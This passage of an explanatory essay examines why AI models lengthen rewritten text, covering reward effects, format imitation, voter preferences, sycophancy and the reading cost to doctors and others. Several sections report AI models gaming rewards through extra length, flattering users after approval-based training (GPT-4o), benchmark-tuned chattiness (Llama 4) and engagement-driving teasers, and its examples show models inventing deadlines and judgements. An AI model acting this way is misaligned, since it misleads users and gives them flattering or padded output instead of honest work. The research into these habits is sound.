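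*CoRe* (2026) describes a model that rewrites search queries for a video service. Its reward depended on how much better the rewritten query matched videos that users had clicked on than videos they had ignored. The model learned to add clauses covering several things the user might have meant. These additions raised the reward because the scoring program gave slightly higher scores to queries that shared more words with the videos. The program also cut off queries at a maximum length before scoring them, so text beyond the limit didn't lower the reward. This is a clear example of a reward lengthening a rewrite, although a search query doesn't have to be pleasant to read.

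A reward can favour extra words even when the goal is simpler text. In *Reinforcement Learning for improving Large Language Models' Catalan text simplification capabilities*, Ayguadé Domingo, Bott and Saggion (2026) wanted to use the SARI score as a reward. SARI compares the words a model keeps, adds and deletes with those in a human simplification. Their model sometimes kept writing until it reached the maximum length. These outputs often scored higher than the same outputs cut short, because the extra text made them more likely to contain words from the human version. The researchers added a length penalty before training, so their study doesn't show how much longer the simplifications would have become without one.

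In creative writing, a reward model can also encourage comments about the text. *Writing-Zero* (2025) compared two versions of a Qwen model trained with different reward models and different algorithms. The version trained with a conventional reward model, which gave each text a single score, wrote responses that were 45% longer on average. Unnecessary explanations or praise of its own writing made up about three fifths of the extra length. Such comments are easier for a user to find and delete than padding within the text.

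These examples show that rewards can lengthen rewrites, but they don't show how often this happens in the models people use. Llama 3.1 shortened most of the essays in CLEAR, and in the repeated-rewriting experiment by Perez and colleagues, the instruction-trained models settled at shorter lengths than their base versions. These results would be hard to explain if rewards always favoured longer text, unless other parts of training outweighed that effect.

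The results would make more sense if the reward rose with length only up to a point. Singhal and colleagues' length-only reward rose until an answer reached a target length, then fell. In rewriting, such a reward would favour lengthening a short note and shortening a long essay, which is the pattern in CLEAR. But a reward model that sees the source text might favour a different length for each source, and the question-answering studies don't measure whether this happens.

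## Do models copy the usual length of a format?

Emails and reports have usual parts and a usual length. A model may have learned both from examples, and may reproduce them when asked for one of these formats, even if the source contains little. If so, short notes would grow even if training had never rewarded long text.

### A two-line note becomes a report

Suppose a manager types a status note of 17 words:

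> Moved 12 of 14 sites to the new server.
>
> Last two waiting on licence keys from vendor.

She asks a model to turn it into a report. This invented result has 99 words, including the headings and the title, "Server Migration Status Report".

| Heading | Text | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | This report summarises the current status of the server migration project. | Template |
| Background | The project aims to move all 14 sites to the new server. | Template, filled in from the note |
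| Progress | Twelve of the 14 sites have moved to the new server. | Note |
| Issues | The remaining two sites are waiting for licence keys from the vendor. | Note |
| Risks | Further delays to the keys could affect the completion date. | Template, filled in with a guess |
| Next steps | The team will continue to follow up with the vendor and will move the remaining sites once the keys arrive. | Template, filled in with a guess |
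| Conclusion | Overall, the migration is progressing well, with most sites now moved. | Template, repeating the note and adding a judgement |

Only the 23 words under "Progress" and "Issues" pass on what the manager wrote. The other 76 are there because reports usually have those parts. Some of them also add new claims. The manager didn't mention a completion date or anyone following up with the vendor, and may not think the migration is going well.

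If a template adds a fixed number of words T, and the model uses c words for each word of the source, then:

length ratio = T ÷ source length + c

Here T is 76 and c is 23 ÷ 17, or about 1.35, so the ratio is 5.8. The same template around a 500-word note would give a ratio of about 1.5. Fixed parts can therefore explain why short texts grow the most. Long texts shrink only if the model also condenses their content, perhaps because it has learned that status reports usually fit on a page.

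### How a model decides where to stop

A model predicts the end of a text the same way it predicts the next word. One of its tokens marks the end, and *Large Language Models* (2026), a mathematical introduction, explains that a response is essentially complete once the model produces that token. The examples in supervised fine-tuning also finish with an end marker, so the model learns where each kind of text tends to stop. Emails often end after the sender's name but rarely after a sentence about missing figures, so when Daniel's model had covered everything in his note, the most likely continuation was still an apology and a sign-off.

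If a model had the same probability p of stopping after every sentence, its texts would average 1 ÷ p sentences, which is five when p is 0.2 and ten when p is 0.1. In practice, p depends on what the model has just written, and should be close to 0 after a heading such as "Next steps" and close to 1 after a signature.

Models often write past an acceptable stopping point. In *Controlling Vocabulary, Syntax, and Length in Image Descriptions* (2026), a fine-tuned model was asked for descriptions of 30 to 40 words, and 253 of its descriptions were too long. In 92% of those, an earlier sentence had ended within the requested range. The study doesn't establish why the model continued, but the images may have had more details to describe.

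A model also seems to have an expected answer length before it writes the first word. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple program to predict the length of an answer from a model's internal state at the end of the prompt. On ordinary-language questions and problems, the program's error was 12 to 43% smaller than the error from always guessing the median length. With Llama 3.1 on school mathematics problems, shifting the internal state along the direction the program had identified made answers longer or shorter. Predicting from the prompt's length and wording alone gave about half of the program's improvement over guessing the median, so part of the expected length may come from the kind of request.

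*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) found that such predictions worked better for instruction-trained models than for their base versions. This would make sense if models learn usual lengths from fine-tuning examples, although some of these models were also trained with RLHF.

### Do longer examples produce longer answers?

The most direct evidence concerns the longest texts a model can write. In *LongWriter*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open model GLM-4-9B on three versions of the same 180,000 chat examples. They removed answers longer than 500 words from the first version, 1,000 words from the second and 2,000 words from the third. When they asked the three resulting models for articles of 500 to 4,000 words, the longest were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words respectively.

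Pretraining on much longer documents was not enough to make the model write long texts. The versions with limits of 1,000 and 2,000 words differed by only about 3,400 examples, but the longest output doubled with the higher limit. Eight widely used models of the time also stopped at around 2,000 words when asked for more. Adding 6,000 longer examples to the training data raised the limit for existing models to more than 10,000 words.

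These results are about the maximum length, whereas complaints about rewriting concern the usual length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) studied the usual length by fine-tuning two versions of each model. One was trained on the 1,000 longest answers in Alpaca, a collection written mostly by an OpenAI model, and the other on the 1,000 answers that GPT-3.5 had scored highest. The version trained on the longest answers wrote answers 2.4 times as long as the other version did for the smaller of two Llama 2 models, 2.0 times as long for the larger and 1.9 times as long for Mistral.

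Other things besides example length affected how long the answers were. After training on the same 1,000 long examples, the smaller Llama gave answers almost twice as long as Mistral's. Another collection, LIMA, had examples more than twice as long as these, but models trained on it gave answers of similar length.

Zhao and colleagues also forced the models trained on shorter examples to keep writing by blocking the end marker for the first 150 tokens. These models' answers became about as long as those of the model trained on the longest examples, but GPT-4 and PaLM 2 still preferred that model's answers. The long examples had apparently taught it what to put in a long answer as well as when to stop.

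More recent work shows that examples can also shorten text. Chitale, Shetye and colleagues (2026, *One Reference or Many?*) fine-tuned an image-captioning model on either separate human captions, which averaged 14 tokens, or merged versions of them, which averaged 28. The model's captions then averaged about 12 and 25 tokens respectively, down from 128 before fine-tuning. The merged captions kept every distinct detail from the originals, so at least some of their extra length was useful.

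*Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* reports a similar effect for questions about images. Models trained on concise, correct data answered in about 30 tokens. Judging from the paper's reported costs, the largest model would have used nearly twice as many tokens if trained on the original data, and it would have been less accurate. The study comes from DatologyAI, a company that selects training data for clients.

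A model can also pick up the style that goes with the length. In *π²* (2026), a small model fine-tuned on a larger model's reasoning produced outputs with a very similar range of lengths to the larger model's. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that when Mistral added long worked reasoning to a chat model's training examples, the model scored higher in science and mathematics but began to reflect and backtrack excessively. In *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* (2026), standard fine-tuning on one collection of mathematics problems gave the longest answers of any method tested but much lower accuracy than the others.

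The extra length may add information. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) finds that fine-tuned models generally write longer text than their base versions, and that the words in this longer text remain hard to predict. In the study, this counts as a sign that the text remains informative. But a deadline the model made up is also hard to predict, so this measure can't show whether readers learn anything true.

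### Examples of rewriting

These studies mostly used questions, articles and captions, but *RewriteLM* (Shu, Luo and colleagues, 2023) reports lengths for examples of rewriting used to train Google models. Revisions by Wikipedia editors averaged 0.90 times the length of the original passages, while rewrites by a language model averaged 2.10 times. A model that imitated the model-written rewrites would learn to roughly double the length, on average.

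The instructions partly explain the gap. Another model wrote the instructions for the model-written set, and they included requests such as "make it more engaging", which encourage additions. For the study's test set, people wrote paraphrases that averaged the same length as the source and more formal versions that averaged 1.12 times its length.

A model trained on another model's writing can pick up its habits. Bai and colleagues point out that many fine-tuning datasets consist of answers from leading models and so inherit those models' length limits. The datasets probably inherit the models' usual lengths too.

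### Losing the extremes of human writing

If models imitate typical texts, their writing should vary less than human writing of the same kind. Ju, Blix and Williams (2025) tested this in *Domain Regeneration* with open Llama and Mistral models. They gave the models the openings of Wikipedia and news articles and asked for full articles. For forum posts that explain things simply, they gave only the thread's title.

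The models' texts varied less than the human texts on nearly every measure of sentence structure and reading difficulty, and had fewer extreme cases. For example, human and Llama 2 news articles had almost the same average reading level (12.6 and 12.7 school grades), but the standard deviation was 8.2 for the human articles and 2.1 for Llama 2's. Using the same prompt for every news article may have contributed, since the human articles came from many writers with different aims.

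The models made the simple explanations even simpler and the Wikipedia articles more complex. Ju and colleagues conclude that models distinguish between kinds of text but exaggerate the differences.

The models also added parts that the format doesn't normally have. Llama 2 ended an encyclopedia article about the letter A with a paragraph beginning "In conclusion", which called A "an important and versatile letter". Wikipedia articles don't usually have conclusions, so the model may have followed the format of school essays here. A user who asks for an email could get parts that belong in a report.

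The study can't show how long the models' texts would have been without a minimum, because the prompts required at least 700 words for Wikipedia, 500 for news and 100 for forum posts.

### "Not a course but a journey"

Models may also copy figures of speech typical of a genre. One example is epanorthosis, in which a writer strengthens, softens or retracts something just said. People associate chatbots with a form that rejects a modest description, usually unnecessarily, before offering a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation."

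Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted this form in English texts by people and by three Claude models. The table shows uses per 10,000 words in five of the genres.

| Genre | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| News | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Informal answers to questions | 8.2 | 1.3 |

The low rate in informal answers suggests that models have learned which genres use the figure and, as in Ju and colleagues' study, exaggerate the differences between them. A reward for sounding emphatic might be expected to increase the figure in every genre. However, the samples were small, and only the results for speeches and informal answers were statistically significant. Neither would remain so after correcting for the number of genres tested. The human speeches, by Abraham Lincoln and others, also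 dated from the 19th and early 20th centuries.

The count may also be wrong. Boggia checked an Italian version of the counting program and found that 82% of the cases it flagged in model text were genuine, compared with only 17% in human text. If the English version has the same fault, the human rates are too high, and the models may not underuse the figure.

Boggia thinks RLHF is probably the main cause of the overuse, with promotional writing in the training data also contributing. He did not compare models before and after RLHF, so his counts can't settle the question. His other experiments show that examples can change the habit. Fine-tuning a small open model on 797 plainly worded Italian texts cut its rate from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words.

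The figure itself adds little length. If each use in the models' speeches wasted five words, those words would make up less than 2% of the text.

### Separating imitation from reward

In CLEAR, short texts grew and long ones shrank. The models could have been copying the usual length of the format, but a reward that is highest at a certain length could also explain this.

A model can also learn from rewards to write very long texts without any examples to imitate. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025) describes a Qwen model trained this way through reinforcement learning. In other cases the effects of rewards and imitation are hard to separate, because fine-tuning examples often come from models that have already been through RLHF. A model trained only by imitation can then pick up a length that came from a reward.

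Researchers could separate the causes by inventing two formats, "brellin" and "tovic", so that the base model could not have already learned their usual lengths. They would fine-tune one copy of the model on 100-word brellins and 400-word tovics, and another copy on examples with the lengths swapped. Both copies would then rewrite the same sources, some of 50 words and some of 1,000, in each format. Finally, the researchers would train both copies further, using a reward model that had not been trained on either format, and repeat the test.

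| Cause | 50-word sources | 1,000-word sources | Swapping the example lengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format imitation | Grow | Shrink | Swaps the output lengths |
| Reward that always rises with length | Grow | Grow | No effect |
| Reward that peaks at 300 words | Grow | Shrink | No effect |

If imitation and reward both affect length, the two formats would differ in length after fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning would then shift both in the same direction. Comparing the size of that difference with the size of the shift would show how much imitation and reward each contribute.

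A simpler test is to ask a current model to turn the same note into a text message, an email and a report. Large differences in length would show that the name of the format matters, but not whether the model learned this from examples. The differences could also come from training with a reward model that rewards more length in a report than in a text message.

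## Do habits learned from user approval add words?

A reply to a rewriting request often contains more than the rewritten text. The model may praise the request, announce what follows, sum up the result and offer more help. Suppose Daniel's model puts these 43 words around the email to Marta:

| Part | Text | Words |
|---|---|---|
| Praise | Great idea to let Marta know in advance! | 8 |
| Announcement | Here's a polished, professional version of your email: | 8 |
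| Recap | This version explains why you can't attend, suggests a new time and mentions the missing figures. | 16 |
| Offer | Would you like me to make it shorter or more formal? | 11 |

Counting the whole reply raises the length ratio from 5.6 to 7.3. Daniel has to read the words around the email, but Marta never sees them if he copies only the email. The same words would add only about 2% to a 2,000-word report.

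The announcement is useful because it shows where the email starts. A recap would also help if it listed what the model had added, such as the invented Wednesday deadline, so Daniel could remove it. The recap in the table only repeats what he is about to send.

People often confuse two explanations for these habits. One is that users approve of replies that contain them, and training on that approval makes them more common. The other is that companies design replies to keep people chatting. But users don't always chat longer when they approve of a reply. They may give a perfect email a thumbs-up and leave, or send three more messages after getting a poor one.

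### What people vote for

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors enter a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to train reward models on paid comparisons. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), from the group that ran the site, introduced style control, a way to estimate how far length and formatting affect the votes. It measures length as a relative difference:

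relative length difference = (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

A 40-token answer has a difference of 0.33 from a 20-token one, while a 520-token answer has a difference of only 0.02 from a 500-token one. LMSYS calculated similar differences for lists, headings and bold text, rescaled them all, and estimated a weight for each:

log-odds that A wins = strength of A − strength of B + 0.249 × length + 0.031 × lists + 0.024 × headings + 0.019 × bold

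If the rescaling expresses each difference in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong model's answer would win about 56% of the time. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win less than 51% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the calculation, the weight for lists was 0.111, so much of the apparent preference for lists may be a preference for the longer answers that contain them.

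The table shows how style control changed the overall ranks of four models.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-2-mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

LMSYS points out that these results are observational. A step-by-step explanation makes an answer longer and may also make it better, so some of the votes credited to length may have been votes for quality. Style control also changes only the ranking, so a developer who trains a model on the raw votes will still reward whatever voters liked, including length.

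The estimates have changed little since. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, an April 2025 update by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, put the weight for length at 0.238. *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, published by the site under its next name, LMArena, found the style weights fairly stable in votes from April to July 2025. But the effects depend on the task. In August 2025, the site stopped using style control by default for search answers because style affected those votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

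Voters on a second platform showed a similar preference for longer replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes an app that occasionally asks people to compare two replies during their own conversations. A reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter than its rival and 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked first before any adjustment for style but fell to fourth when Scale AI controlled for length. A gap of 2,000 tokens is far larger than any greeting or recap, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of 43 extra words.

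Tone is more relevant to the text added around a rewrite. Chen and colleagues used a Gemini model to sort the chatbots' responses by tone. Very positive responses, including enthusiastic and highly encouraging ones, beat neutral responses 64% of the time. That figure doesn't adjust for length, and cheerful responses may also be longer. When the calculation included length and formatting, a very positive tone had a weight of 0.029 and a neutral tone had a weight of −0.026, both much closer to zero than the weight for length. Voters therefore seem to like some warmth, but a cheerful tone can come from an answer's wording as well as from an added compliment.

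These votes don't show whether people prefer a rewrite with praise or a recap around it. LMArena's categories include coding, mathematics and creative writing, but not rewriting. If voters respond to relative length, extra words should affect short rewrites most. Adding Daniel's 43 words to the 31-word minimal email would make a relative difference of 0.41, compared with 0.04 if they were added to a 500-word report. But voters who prefer longer answers on average may dislike a recap of an email they have just read.

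### A Llama 4 model tuned for voters

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it advertised an Arena score for Maverick that came from an experimental chat version, not the model people could download. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that this version ranked second, or fifth with style control. After testers noticed that Maverick behaved differently outside the Arena, LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. The experimental version consistently wrote longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The standard version later ranked 32nd.

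LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena then changed its policies. Its earlier rules had not specifically forbidden customised models, according to Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, and Meta had labelled the model experimental. Meta said that the model was a version optimised for chat and that the company tests many variants.

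The case is good evidence that a model tuned to please voters can become wordier, but weaker evidence that the extra words won the votes. Controlling for length and formatting lowered the experimental version by only three places, while the standard version ranked 30 places below it. Small differences in score can move a model many places, so the comparison is rough, but something else probably helped too. Tone may have contributed, since the experimental version dropped when Chen and colleagues controlled for style, tone and emojis together. Emojis probably had little effect, because their estimated weight was almost zero.

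Meta was trying to win comparisons between single answers here. That fits the explanation based on approval, and doesn't show that Meta wanted longer conversations.

### Thumbs-up ratings and GPT-4o

OpenAI has described a case in which it made user approval a direct part of the training reward. On April 25, 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

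OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable responses, so the new reward probably made sycophancy worse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

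Before release, OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' response.

OpenAI's account supports the idea that approval can teach a model to praise people, but it doesn't mention the length of replies. Sycophancy can add words, as when a model compliments Daniel before rewriting his note. It can also leave the length unchanged, as when a model writes "this is a strong plan" instead of "this plan has a gap".

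It is also weak evidence that the habit was deliberate. OpenAI says the result was unintended and withdrew the update within days. But the trials with users tracked usage patterns as well as ratings, so continued use could have influenced the decision to release the update.

### Do closing offers keep people talking?

Offering further help is the habit that looks most like an attempt to prolong use. In March 2026, users complained about a more provocative form, in which ChatGPT hinted at something interesting without saying what it was. The news site Particle.news reports that OpenAI promised fewer endings such as "if you want" and "you'll never believe". Some users had called the endings a way to drive engagement, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT because of them.

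In a rewrite, a teaser might be "If you want, I can tell you the one phrase here that managers hate." It is hardly longer than Daniel's offer of a shorter version, but it withholds advice that the model could have used in the email. The complaints show that people suspected a motive, but they don't show why the model wrote this way, and teasers reduce overall use if enough people leave because of them.

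*DarkBench* (2025), a test for manipulative behaviour in chatbots, gave 14 models the same questions and had other models label the responses. One category was user retention, and its rate reached 97% for Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. This rate doesn't separate closing offers from other ways of holding a user's attention. The test collected one response per question and had no human users, so it can't show whether anyone stayed longer.

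Real conversations provide some evidence about praise, but from an extreme group. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that conversations continued for more than twice as many messages after the chatbot expressed romantic interest as after chatbot messages that didn't. They also continued longer after chatbot messages that ascribed grand significance. The chatbot's words need not be the cause, since a person who is already absorbed may prompt such messages and keep chatting anyway. These conversations are also very different from one in which a chatbot compliments an email.

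Research on waiting times better illustrates how approval and continued use can differ. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) analysed about 324,000 conversations on the French comparison site compar:IA, and visitors asked a second question in 23% of them. To isolate the effect of waiting, it used days when the same models were also slow for other visitors. Its estimate implies that doubling the wait for the first answer would reduce the share of conversations with a second question by about 1.4 percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, but a simpler comparison gave nearly the same result.

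In Scale AI's votes, by contrast, people tended to favour replies that took longer to load, after adjustment for length and formatting. Scale AI suspects they read a longer wait as a sign of a more thorough answer. The platforms and methods differ, but the results suggest that a feature can win approval and still discourage people from continuing. Both results concern waiting time rather than the number of words, since both comparisons allow for the answer itself.

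No one seems to have published a measurement of how praise, recaps or offers around a rewrite affect users' ratings or how long they keep using the tool. Researchers could test this by giving people the same rewritten email and adding an offer of more help for a random half. If people rated the version with the offer higher, that would show that approval could teach the habit. If they sent more follow-up messages, that would show that the offer prolongs use. Finding out whether a company intended this would still require evidence about its decisions, such as the goals it set for training.

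### Reasons for courtesy and for brevity

Developers' public statements mostly oppose these habits. OpenAI says that its Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy. That would cover insincere praise, but not necessarily a recap that is sincere but unnecessary. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced fewer unnecessary caveats and dead ends, and described the update as a direct response to user feedback. So feedback can shorten answers as well as lengthen them, especially when people complain about a specific habit instead of choosing between two answers.

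Some courtesy belongs in the rewritten text. For TWiT's *Here's Why AI Sounds So Generic* (2026), the presenter Mikah Sargent asked GPT-6 in five separate chats for a short text message cancelling dinner with a friend. All five messages included an apology, and none gave a made-up reason. Most people would apologise too, so the apologies are weak evidence of a habit learned from approval. A reply to a worried patient may need even more courtesy.

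The cost of generating text also gives some companies a reason to keep replies short. Daniel's 43 extra words come to about 52 tokens. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, adding them to a million replies a day would cost about $190,000 a year. An accepted offer costs more because the model has to write another reply. If one user in ten accepts and gets another 140-word email, that adds an average of 14 words per original reply, more than the offer contains.

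Who bears this cost depends on how people pay. A company that charges a flat subscription pays for the extra words itself, though it may accept that if they help keep subscribers. A developer that charges by the token earns more from longer replies, which gives the businesses buying access a reason to ask for shorter ones.

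## What does longer text cost readers?

The person who asked a model for text is usually the first to read its extra words, because they have to check the text before sending it. Hospitals have the best data on how long checking takes, because their record systems log the time doctors spend on each message.

### Drafted replies to patients

In 2023, a language model began drafting replies to patients' online portal messages for doctors at the University of California San Diego, who could edit or ignore the drafts. Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, followed 122 doctors there. Fifty-two volunteered to receive drafts, and the researchers randomly chose 25 of them to start three weeks before the rest. The other 70 doctors received no drafts and served as a comparison group.

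The researchers analysed 10,679 replies. They counted every reply by a doctor who had access to drafts, whether or not the doctor used one.

| Measure | Estimated change with drafts | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Time reading before starting a reply | +21.8% | +5.2% to +41.0% |
| Time writing the reply | −5.9% | −16.6% to +6.2% |
| Length of the reply | +17.9% | +10.1% to +26.2% |

The fall in writing time could easily be due to chance. Before the drafts were introduced, these doctors typically read for about 26 seconds and wrote for about 70. From those baselines, the estimates amount to about six more seconds of reading and four fewer of writing, so the doctors saved no time.

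The reading time in the table is for doctors, who now had to read a draft as well as the patient's message. Nobody timed the patients. A 17.9% increase would add about 45 characters, or perhaps eight words, to a 250-character reply, so a patient who receives one reply would spend only two or three more seconds reading.

Doctors sometimes cut the drafts heavily. For a patient with knee and elbow pain, the model wrote a 103-word draft suggesting that an X-ray or physical therapy might be necessary. The doctor kept only the opening sentence and sent a 59-word reply advising an examination before any X-ray. In another case, the doctor kept the draft's pleasantries, including good wishes for a trip to Thailand, but rewrote much of the medical content. The draft had 160 words and the reply had 173.

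A Dutch study, *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025), found a similar trade-off between reading and writing time. It examined 919 replies by 100 clinicians at a university hospital, who could start from a GPT-4 draft or a blank page. The table gives medians, so the reading and writing times don't add up to the totals.

| How the clinician replied | Reading | Writing | Total | Words sent |
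|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s | 34 |
| From the draft, with at least a 10% match to it | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s | 54 |
| From the draft, with less than a 10% match | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s | 37 |

Clinicians who kept a fair amount of the draft spent 14 seconds less writing and 19 seconds more reading than those who started from a blank page. The difference in total time was not statistically significant. Their replies were about 60% longer, but differences in the questions may partly explain this, because the clinicians chose when to use a draft.

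The clinician sometimes wrote more than the model. When a patient asked about a stool test after a norovirus infection, the model drafted about 40 words of plain advice. The clinician sent about 80 words, adding sympathy, a longer wait before the test and a plan in case the result was high.

In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found 35 studies of AI-drafted replies. The drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own replies, and the time savings were inconsistent. Most of the studies used simulated messages or past ones with identifying details removed, so they provide little evidence about time savings in a working clinic.

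Many clinicians nevertheless felt that drafts reduced their burden. They may be right, since a task can take just as long but require less effort. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), people who wrote emails with AI help rated their mental workload about 0.9 points lower on a 7-point scale, and the quality of their text was broadly similar.

### When editing takes longer than writing

A draft saves its user time only if:

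extra reading time + editing time < time to write from scratch

In the Dutch hospital, clinicians who used a draft spent an extra 19 seconds reading and then 74 seconds editing. That total of 93 seconds was about as long as the 88 seconds it took to write from a blank page. Clinicians who discarded most of the draft took longer still, because they had read it and then spent more time writing than colleagues who started without one.

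Clinicians spent more time on longer drafts. Among those who kept a fair amount of the draft, the median total time was 117 seconds for drafts of up to 42 words and 198 seconds for those over 78 words. Some of that gap probably comes from the messages they were answering, since a complicated question tends to get a longer draft and also needs more thought.

Researchers at Dartmouth College examined this problem in 146,000 portal conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary-care doctors. *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, published in 2026, reports that the AI replies were often too long, included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details, and failed to ask follow-up questions. One patient, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux, was worried about constant nausea. The model suggested that she might need to adjust her diet. Shortening this draft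 would not have been enough, and her doctor replaced the suggestion with a question about whether she might be pregnant.

Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, said that changing 75% of a draft may take more time and energy than writing the message from scratch. He guessed that doctors would need to edit less than 30% of a draft for it to help substantially. The researchers have not yet measured how long editing takes, so both thresholds are his own judgement. Burdick also said that doctors he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages.

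The share of words changed is only a rough guide to the work involved. A doctor can delete three sentences of reassurance in a few seconds, but may need several minutes to check one sentence about a drug dose.

*PeerPen* (2026) describes a writing tool for people who support each other in online mental health forums. The tool helped some of them get started, but others found its text generic or clichéd. As in medicine, the drafts saved effort only when they were close enough to what the person wanted to say that editing them took less work than writing something new.

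### Do longer answers confuse people?

The hospital logs measure time, but a long text could also be harder to understand. In *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026) looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 ChatGPT and Gemini conversations about money or health. The conversations came from people in the United States who had agreed to share their chat histories from July to October 2025.

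The main sign of difficulty was a repeated prompt, a request much like one the user had sent earlier in the same conversation. Conversations with longer answers had fewer repeats, the opposite of what we would expect if length confused people. Each extra word in a conversation's average answer multiplied the odds of a repeat by about 0.997, so 100 extra words multiplied them by about 0.74 (0.997^100). For example, if 20% of conversations contained a repeat, the rate would be about 16% for conversations whose answers averaged 100 words longer.

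The association may not mean that longer answers helped. The analysis adjusted for the topic, the user's aim and several features of the text, but not for the number of prompts in a conversation. A conversation with many quick exchanges gives the user more chances to repeat something, and its answers are probably shorter.

Among short answers, more varied vocabulary was associated with fewer repeated prompts. This association weakened as answers got longer, and in the finance conversations it disappeared at about 600 words. Wang and colleagues warn against treating that number as a general threshold. They also counted messages in which users said they did not understand an answer. In finance, longer answers were associated with more of these messages if the prose was dense and fewer if it was not.

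Repeated prompts are only a proxy for difficulty, because the program counted them by comparing words, which doesn't reveal why someone repeated a prompt. For example, a user might ask a chatbot to "compare fixed and variable mortgage rates" and then to "compare fixed and variable mortgage rates for a 10-year loan". The program would count the second prompt as a repeat because it contains all the important words of the first, even though the user may have understood the first answer.

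This matters especially for rewriting, because people who want a better version of an email often send nearly the same instruction again. Conversations in which users asked the model to create something had about 1.6 to 1.7 times the odds of containing a repeated prompt, after adjustment for the other features.

The measure also misses some readers who had trouble. A reader who gives up halfway through a long answer may close the window without typing anything, and one who misunderstands the answer without realizing has no reason to ask again.

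### Length and judgement

A reader may follow a text easily and still fail to notice that it is wrong. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, tested this with 24 working adults, who judged GPT-5's answers to 15 questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer had step-by-step reasoning and a conclusion. In seven, the researchers had made the conclusion wrong but left the reasoning intact. They then sorted the answers into three groups by length.

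The table shows the estimated chance that a participant judged an answer correctly, with uncertainty ranges in brackets.

| GPT-5's answer | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 25% (13–42%) | 54% (36–71%) | 31% (17–49%) |
| Right | 72% (53–85%) | 81% (72–88%) | 80% (54–93%) |

Participants were best at catching wrong answers of medium length. A short explanation may give readers too little to check, while a long one may make it harder to spot a mismatch between the reasoning and the conclusion. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and the seven wrong answers were split into three groups, with only two or three per group on average. One unusually easy question in the medium group could account for much of the difference. The longest answer had only 150 words, about as many as Daniel's email to Marta, so the experiment didn't test how people judge a long report.

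*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) describes a larger experiment on how much people trust longer explanations. In it, 179 people saw answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and judged how likely each answer was to be correct. Some answers came with a long explanation (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model). Others came with a short explanation of 24 to 34 words, or just a statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". The researchers varied how confident the wording sounded separately from its length.

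People were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The longer text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this by how often a person rated a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test favoured no real difference.

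Most participants knew little about the subjects, so they had few ways to check an explanation. An expert might use the extra detail to find a mistake. The models are also old, and their long explanations may have included less detail worth checking than those of current models.

Both experiments used answers to questions, and rewritten text may affect readers differently. But if the effect on confidence carries over, padding can mislead readers as well as take up their time. Marta might trust the invented Wednesday deadline more in a full, polished email than in a two-line note, even though the extra sentences don't support it.

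### Credible text with fewer facts

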